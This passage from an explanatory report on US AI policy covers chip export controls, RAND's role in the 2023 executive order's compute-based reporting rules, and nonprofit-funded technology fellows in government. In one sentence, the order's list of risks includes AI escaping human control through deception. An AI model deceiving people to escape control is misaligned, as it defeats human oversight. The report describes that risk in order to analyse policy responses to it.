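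Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk said that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls came in. A blanket ban under the foreign direct product rule could have prevented much of this increase, but the administration preferred to negotiate with its allies. One person close to the talks told The Wire China that American equipment companies had persuaded officials to accept narrow rules, and thought this may have been a mistake.

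In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip that SMIC had made with older lithography machines. *High Technology Competition*, an online textbook, notes that the chip was behind TSMC's 3 nm generation and that SMIC reportedly had to discard many of the chips it made. Khan and Flynn had predicted in 2020 that Chinese factories could not get beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future without EUV machines. The phone was consistent with their forecast but surprised many people who had expected the controls to stop China earlier.

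The quantity of chips is as important as their quality. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far too few for its own needs. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, disputed the assumption that China couldn't make enough to export. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an article in Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the controls, reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If the figures are right, a protected company is growing quickly, as opponents of a chip ban had feared. But they do not show how many chips China would have had if it could also have bought freely from Nvidia, and Chhabra is right that this is the comparison to make.

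Nvidia lost less than it had feared. Its revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but its sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. ITIF (2025), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, agreed that the government should keep advanced AI from the Chinese military but called cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". CNAS (2023), which supports governing AI through chips, also criticized the controls. It argued that they covered harmless buyers, that chips still got through, and that in the long run they might push customers away from American technology, which would leave Washington with less to withhold.

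China retaliated by restricting exports of important minerals. Buchanan himself thought the value of the lead in computing power depended on what the United States did with it. He said the best defence of the policy was that it bought time, and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". In the interview he was mostly concerned with military use, but people who supported the controls because of catastrophic risk would have to apply the same standard to safety research as well.

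### Later changes, to 2026

The Biden administration kept tightening the rules. Before the October 2023 update, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip about as good as the A800, but the White House and the other departments refused. In December 2024, the government restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and extended its authority over foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Buchanan later said the memory restriction should have come much sooner.

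The "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 was a separate policy with a much wider reach. It aimed to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries, as Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reported. It sorted countries into three tiers and, according to CNAS (2025), capped the computing power that most of them could import. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, and Sacks argued that it would prevent legitimate sales to friendly countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, but most of the 2022 controls on China were still in force that August. The administration's AI plan, published in July, proposed adding controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

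The administration was less consistent about the chips themselves. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) reported that it restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. This weakened the argument Biden's officials had always made to allies and to China, that the controls were about security and were not for sale. The White House had also closed the NSC directorate that designed the policy, and so lost most of the people who could advise on the details.

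In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, briefed journalists about the decision the next day. The H200 has the same calculation score as the H100, which is more than three times the 2022 limit and almost seven times the H20's score. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would consider licence applications for such chips case by case instead of normally refusing them.

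Once the United States allowed chip sales to China again while still restricting chipmaking machines, its policy looked more like Khan and Flynn's 2020 proposal than the 2022 rule Khan had helped write, but Khan no longer wanted that outcome. When Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a weakened version of an even newer Nvidia chip, Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

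## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

In July 2022, Jason Matheny left the White House to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works mainly for the federal government. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had given RAND at least $26 million to spend as Matheny chose. RAND researchers also helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023.

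### How RAND came to study AI risk

The US Army Air Forces set up RAND at the end of the Second World War to keep civilian scientists working on military problems. RAND became famous for its work on nuclear strategy. In the mid-1950s, two of its researchers, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, worked with Herbert Simon on the Logic Theorist, which many historians count as the first AI program. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, said that postwar officials had needed basic analysis of nuclear weapons before they could settle on a strategy, and that officials now were at a similar point with AI.

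Matheny had the contacts to revive this kind of work. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he supplied for a House hearing, shows that he had also worked at Oxford University before joining IARPA. In March 2023 he told a Senate committee that companies outside the usual national security frameworks were driving AI, and that the expertise needed to assess it was concentrated in the private sector (Matheny, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). The next month he warned senators that large models could help people develop "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). He had doubts about an open letter calling for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. Defense Daily reported that he thought countries would find it very hard to agree on a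 verifiable pause.

Matheny's critics often cite a talk he gave to an effective altruism audience in 2017, while he was at IARPA. He said government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists, that even fairly junior staff could have great influence, and that working for contractors and think tanks was another route to influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who said Matheny had since placed people who shared his views throughout government and its contractors. RAND replied that he wanted a wide range of views and simply encouraged talented young people to enter public service. The talk is good evidence that Matheny saw government work as a way to advance the movement's goals, but weak evidence of what the people he later hired believed.

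### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy had funded RAND long before Matheny arrived. In 2014 it paid $103,000 for a report on how Vermont might legalise marijuana, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. That grant covered a single report with a fixed subject and deadline, whereas the gifts that began in 2023 were much larger and Matheny could decide how to spend them.

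| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $10m (later listed as $14m) | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | $2.5m | The same two programmes as in April 2023 |
| Undated, after July 2024 | $6m | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
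| May 2025 | $2.5m | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |

These gifts add up to at least $37 million. Politico reported the biosecurity gift as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy later listed $14 million for the same purpose, having either enlarged the gift or made another. Its notice of the $6 million gift also mentions support in July 2024 but not the amount. Politico's total of "more than $15 million" combines the AI and biosecurity gifts of spring 2023, whereas the $16 million that Senator Ted Cruz later cited combines that year's two AI gifts.

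As it had at CSET, Open Philanthropy found a director it trusted and let him choose the work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains the first gift by his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* has the same terms, as do Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The director therefore decided which of the donor's interests RAND would pursue. The gifts were a small part of RAND's budget, since its income was more than $300 million a year. They mattered more to its AI work, because most of RAND's other money was for answering clients' questions.

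Other donors followed. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million from a group of philanthropists for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major AI safety donor, gave RAND's technology centre $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. RAND has since built on that centre and its biosecurity centre to create a larger one. The new centre works on the security of AI systems, computing power and biological threats, and donors support much of its research, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

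RAND's research has not always supported the donors' fears. In January 2024, RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Christopher Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Critics of RAND's warnings could cite this result, but it is little evidence about current models because the models of 2023 were weak by later standards.

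RAND has also questioned the race with China more directly than much of CSET's early work did. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller discussed their paper on artificial general intelligence, which they loosely defined as AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of tasks. They argued that states may behave unpredictably if they expect the winner to take everything, and that the United States should focus on avoiding conflict and disaster along the way. Danzig had made a similar argument in 2018. RAND's military history also helps such work be taken seriously. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a columnist who distrusted most people warning about AI found sensible proposals in a RAND report that a friend had recommended.

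### What section 4 required

An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, but it cannot give them new ones. Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have mostly used this Korean War law to put urgent government orders ahead of civilian ones, but it also lets the government demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. Biden could therefore use it to make AI developers submit reports, but not to make them ask permission before training or releasing a model.

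Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contained the reporting rules. They covered "dual-use foundation models", defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data and might perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. The last is close to the accident Karnofsky worried about in 2016, when few people in government discussed it.

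Nobody can measure these abilities before a model exists, so the order used training compute as a temporary test until the Commerce Department defined a better one. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, and one trained with far less compute than the general threshold might still help someone design a dangerous virus.

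Developers also had to report their plans for training such models, the results of safety tests, and how they protected their models' weights, the learned parameters that a thief could copy. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the model threshold in

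10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or just under 12 days. Real training runs often achieve around 40% of the theoretical speed, so the same run would take about a month.

Other parts of section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for testing AI, and the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. They also called for rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which federally funded researchers would have to follow when choosing a supplier.

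### Which models were above the threshold

Meta disclosed enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, for anyone to check it against the threshold. It had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or less than two-fifths of the general threshold. OpenAI, Google and xAI published less about their models, and the figures for them below are rounded estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute.

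| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | about 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Below |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Above |
| ESM3 (proteins) | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Above |

The best-known general models released while the order was in force were all below its reporting threshold. The White House had set the threshold high enough to exclude existing products but give the government notice of the next generation. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, but xAI may have had to report it earlier because companies also had to report planned training.

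DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows the weakness of relying on compute. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 competed with leading American models despite using a thirtieth of the compute in the order's threshold. The order let Commerce change the threshold as training methods improved, but Commerce would have had to keep updating it.

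### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported RAND's involvement in December 2023. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), the reporter Brendan Bordelon said he had found that RAND staff, some of whom had come from the Biden administration, had shaped parts of the order. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting where other employees raised concerns about RAND's AI work. Some feared that since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a way to bring effective altruist ideas into policy.

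Cruz cited Politico's more specific findings in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, and other RAND staff had reportedly given officials "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote, citing Politico, that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's drafting help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson had described a smaller contribution, saying RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions.

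In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. This is consistent with what Cruz said Matheny had admitted, since Matheny could have known about his staff's work without doing any of it himself. But the denial is narrow, because Matheny had hired the staff and controlled the gifts, and so could have influenced the order without writing any of it.

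Think tanks commonly help officials with drafts, and Bordelon himself did not find the closeness between RAND and the White House particularly strange. He was more concerned about the donor, Open Philanthropy, which had ties to the leading AI companies. He thought it attached few conditions to its funding beyond naming a subject, but that its money had made critics in Washington reluctant to speak on the record. RAND said the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations. Bordelon and RAND could both be right, since funding can affect what people study without determining their conclusions.

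The White House also had other sources for these ideas. Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, worked on the order. In July 2023, seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cyber risks before release and protect their weights. Section 4 of the order required companies to report on some of these measures. Without RAND, Biden would probably still have issued an order covering the most powerful models, though it might have set a different threshold or included less on biology. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a critical 2026 article on these ties, still cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's links to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating their opinions.

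### Cruz and the six recommendations

Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. His only support was a footnote in which he asked readers to compare the order with Alstott's written testimony (Alstott 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He did not list the recommendations or match any of them to a section of the order. A recommendation could therefore count as "captured" whether the order used Alstott's wording or merely dealt with the same subject.

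The reported drafts are much better evidence of RAND's influence than the similarity between Alstott's testimony and the executive order. Even a perfect match would not prove that the White House had adopted his recommendations. He testified only six weeks before Biden signed the very long order, and officials must have written much of it by then. If Alstott was already giving them drafts, his testimony and the order may both have come from the same discussions. Officials could also have heard similar advice from others, such as Gregory Allen of CSIS, who testified alongside Alstott and Murdick (U.S. Senate, 2023).

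The letter has other problems. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny was on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Matheny joined in September 2023 but, according to Anthropic, stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was therefore a trustee when Biden signed the order, which is a fair reason for concern. RAND had called him "financially disinterested" and said it had reviewed the appointment.

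Cruz argued more broadly that the administration wanted to use AI safety rules to control speech, and that RAND had already helped it control speech on social media. He pointed to RAND's government contracts for research on disinformation. That research is poor evidence about the reporting rules, which applied to models because of their training compute and possible use in attacks, regardless of the opinions they expressed.

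Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the order, name everyone who had advised the government on it and identify staff who had been paid by other organisations. These were reasonable questions, since the work had taken place out of public view. But he was the senior member of the committee's minority, so he could not force RAND to answer.

### Alstott's licensing proposal

Alstott had privately proposed licensing, a much stronger measure than reporting. On 19 April 2023, he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that he described the plan as "not a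 RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet.

RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. That explanation is weak, because he had already given the plan to 40 people who might help write laws. Staff who read it would know it came from a senior RAND scientist, while anyone who disagreed had no published text to criticise. Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND the same month. RAND said the money did not influence its recommendations, and Alstott may well have been developing the plan before the money arrived.

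Matheny argued openly for licensing, to the House Science Committee and in *The Washington Post*. Critics said licences would protect established companies, including Anthropic. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny kept recommending it, so he was not simply repeating what the company wanted on licensing. He joined Anthropic's trust a few months later.

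Neither Congress nor Biden adopted licensing. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in their September 2023 framework. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, whom Alstott's testimony had alarmed, joined three colleagues in proposing federal oversight, including licences, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A bill based on this idea followed in December but expired when that Congress ended weeks later. The executive order required companies to report their work to the government but not to get its permission. Cruz's emphasis on the six recommendations obscures the fact that the order omitted RAND's most ambitious proposal.

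### After the revocation

In January 2024, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report their safety test results. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it estimated would apply to at most 15 companies. The law protects confidential business information in such surveys, and the department did not publish the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports revealed anything dangerous or led anyone in government to act.

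Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule, so the compulsory federal reports ended before they became routine. The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the order because the Biden administration had also used it, a week before the revocation, in the short-lived AI diffusion rule to decide which unpublished model weights needed an export licence.

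In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that used the threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, with the same threshold. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶, while the EU chose a threshold ten times lower. Cruz credited RAND with much of section 4 but not specifically with this number, so the threshold's adoption in later laws is clearer evidence of the order's influence than of RAND's.

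In December 2025, Trump tried to limit such state AI laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). The order did not cancel the laws.

By the following spring, his administration was reconsidering federal oversight because of national security concerns. Fortune (2026) called this a "head-spinning policy pirouette" for officials who had attacked Biden's safety measures. In May, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Executive Order 14409 followed in June. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's and that it treated advanced models as potential dual-use tools. But the new order relied on voluntary oversight and did not require licences.

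Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further that month by imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other companies. Three years after Alstott circulated his plan, an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation had used export law, without an act of Congress, to move closer to licensing than Biden's order did.

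## Fellows and borrowed staff in Congress and federal agencies

Outside organisations advised officials and also supplied some of the government's AI staff. Since 2022, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of an Open Philanthropy programme, has paid technical specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Universities and some nonprofits can also lend employees to agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which is how Ben Buchanan moved from Georgetown's CSET to the White House. Horizon's donors pay for its fellows, whereas the government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan, though critics often treat the two arrangements as the same.

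### How the Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for Horizon at CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped with hiring. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that in 2019 he had found people with deep technical knowledge but no policy experience risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them basic AI, and there were few programmes where technical candidates could learn about policy. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial. In January 2022 it awarded $2,869,940 for a first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each including the programme's other costs. Zwetsloot then launched Horizon as a separate organisation.

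Applicants answer written questions, have interviews and do short paid work tests, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Successful applicants train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how government works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon pays for one or two years, and the fellow and host decide what the fellow works on.

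In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. For the 2027 class, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The senior rate is close to the top of the ordinary civil service scale, so raising it much further would risk attracting the people Zwetsloot wanted to avoid.

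The sources of this money have become harder to trace. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Some press coverage dates the Good Ventures gift to 2023, but Horizon reported only $3.9 million in contributions that year, so it had probably recorded a multi-year gift as 2022 income. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants without being publicly named, so outsiders cannot tell how much still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. When Politico asked Zwetsloot in 2023 what share Open Philanthropy was paying, he did not answer.

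### Where the fellows went and what they did

Ten of Horizon's first 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

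On its original application page, Open Philanthropy told candidates that congressional fellows would brief members, draft legislation and build coalitions. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting with technology executives in September 2023.

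The fellowships are good evidence of access but weaker evidence of who wrote what. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the 2022 law that subsidised chip factories, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time.

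Some fellows worked directly on their donors' priorities. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another worked at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls and studied whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. Other fellows did work with no obvious link to catastrophic AI risk, such as checking AI tools for fairness or helping run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks. Lisa Einstein, who joined the government's cybersecurity agency in the first class of fellows, became the agency's first chief AI officer in 2024.

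Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, but the programme at first sought people interested in its funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy wanted candidates with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. In a document last updated in August 2022, it mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity. Horizon later dropped this language, but the effective altruism movement's opportunities board still carried its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice. Even without screening, advertising there will attract more applicants who already worry about catastrophe.

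The first class of fellows was more mixed than this suggests. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published, three had worked at institutes concerned with existential or long-term risk, but Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and Krystal Jackson had organised for Data for Black Lives. In September 2023 that group helped hold a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, as part of an effort to counter the focus on catastrophe. Yang's and Jackson's backgrounds are hard to reconcile with the complaint by Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, that Open Philanthropy's network was "so homogenous" in its ideology.

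Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, found that every fellow had secured a placement and that all who had finished were still in policy or public service. It wrote *Horizon Institute for Public Service* when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, and acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. The fellows it interviewed said that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. This is useful evidence, but applicants already want to work in policy, and some would have found another way to do so.

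### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Politico wrote that the IPA allows nonprofits to pay fellows in Congress, and later articles repeated this. It seems to be a mistake. The law covers executive agencies and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but it does not mention members' offices or committees, which take fellows under House and Senate rules. The difference matters because the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to people on loan to agencies but not to congressional staff. It generally bars officials from matters in which they or their outside employer have a financial interest, but it does not cover the investments of an employer's donors.

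In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details of Buchanan's temporary assignment to the White House, based on documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, by then a White House official, used the IPA to hire Buchanan, who had directed CSET's CyberAI Project. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month. If the government repaid the full amount, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his work in the White House.

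Personal connections mattered, since CSET's founding director hired a colleague from CSET, but the documents don't show that a donor chose Buchanan or told him what to recommend. Buchanan had argued in 2020, before Anthropic existed, that computing power was important, so he cannot have formed that view to help Moskovitz's investment in the company.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply is a good answer to any suggestion that the arrangement was improper. An official on leave from a centre that depends on one donor may still not want to upset that donor, but nobody has produced evidence that this affected Buchanan's advice.

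In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz sent several federal agencies letters about such staff loans. According to the Washington Examiner, he cited "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside. In Buchanan's case, that claim can only be based on his past ties, because the government paid for his time. Cruz did not deny that Washington lacked expertise, and Founders Pledge quotes him as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

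### The conflict-of-interest charge

Open Philanthropy and its donors had many ties to the two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of Asana and OpenAI. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. When Politico published its investigation, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

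Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to potentially write the rules for its own field. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobbying group using an apparently independent foundation to supply foreign policy staff.

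Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship had no policy goals and that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon would refuse money from anyone who appeared to want a specific policy outcome. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. He also said that Open Philanthropy had received no shares for its OpenAI grant, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funder. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

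Skaggs's charge of concealment does not fit the first class of fellows well, because Open Philanthropy had published each fellow's name, background and host. The charge has become more persuasive since then, as Horizon has received more of its money through donor-advised funds. Stretton's rule would remove the conflict, but if applied strictly, it would also keep a fellow paid by a cancer charity out of health policy. Offices could get most of the rule's benefit by publishing each fellow's funders and keeping fellows away from bills that affect a specific company a funder has invested in.

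In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This largely removed his personal interest in Anthropic's success but gave the charity one. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is expected to be one of the two main vehicles for new philanthropy from the AI boom and is a favourite of Anthropic's executives. How much it can give may therefore depend on the value of a company affected by the policies its grantees study.

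Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to similar programmes. The fellowship's first announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, had already compared it to the long-running fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, announced its 16th group, of 15 people, in *Where They're Serving*. According to TechCongress, fellows from its June 2023 group worked for Republicans such as John Thune and Democrats such as Jon Ossoff.

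These programmes have financial ties to Horizon. Cause IQ lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the programmes have closer ties to industry than Horizon, which says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. In 2023 AAAS placed a small group of AI fellows in Congress with support from companies including Google and Microsoft. Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had helped pay for federal technology staff through the Federation of American Scientists, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist at Brown, said that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". Horizon's arrangement is therefore ordinary for Washington, though Stretton's objection would also apply to many of the other programmes.

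### Whether regulation would favour the funders' companies

The conflict matters most if the policies that fellows worked on would have made their funders' companies richer. Raji feared that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, while Levine replied that they would burden those companies and spare start-ups. Who is right depends on where the threshold is set and which competitors are considered.

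At the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, a developer using chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost roughly $140 million. Levine was right that a typical start-up would be nowhere near the threshold. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to cross it, and would need a licence before it had much revenue, while established companies could live on sales of their existing models. Licensing would therefore give the leaders some protection from their closest challengers and put them at a disadvantage against firms with smaller models.

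The companies have not acted as if they all expected to gain. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it. By 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a campaign against state AI laws, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favoured safeguards. Anthropic is the better test because Moskovitz held shares in it. The government came closest to licensing with the export controls of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to take down its models. An administration hostile to the company made that decision, but it shows how risky a licensing power can be for companies that might hope to benefit from it.

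They stood to benefit more directly from chip policy. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Any American developer short of chips would have gained, including Anthropic. Altman had argued that American firms were not short of top chips, and if he was right, the gain would have been small. The Senate added the bill to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

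### How the charge became a partisan weapon

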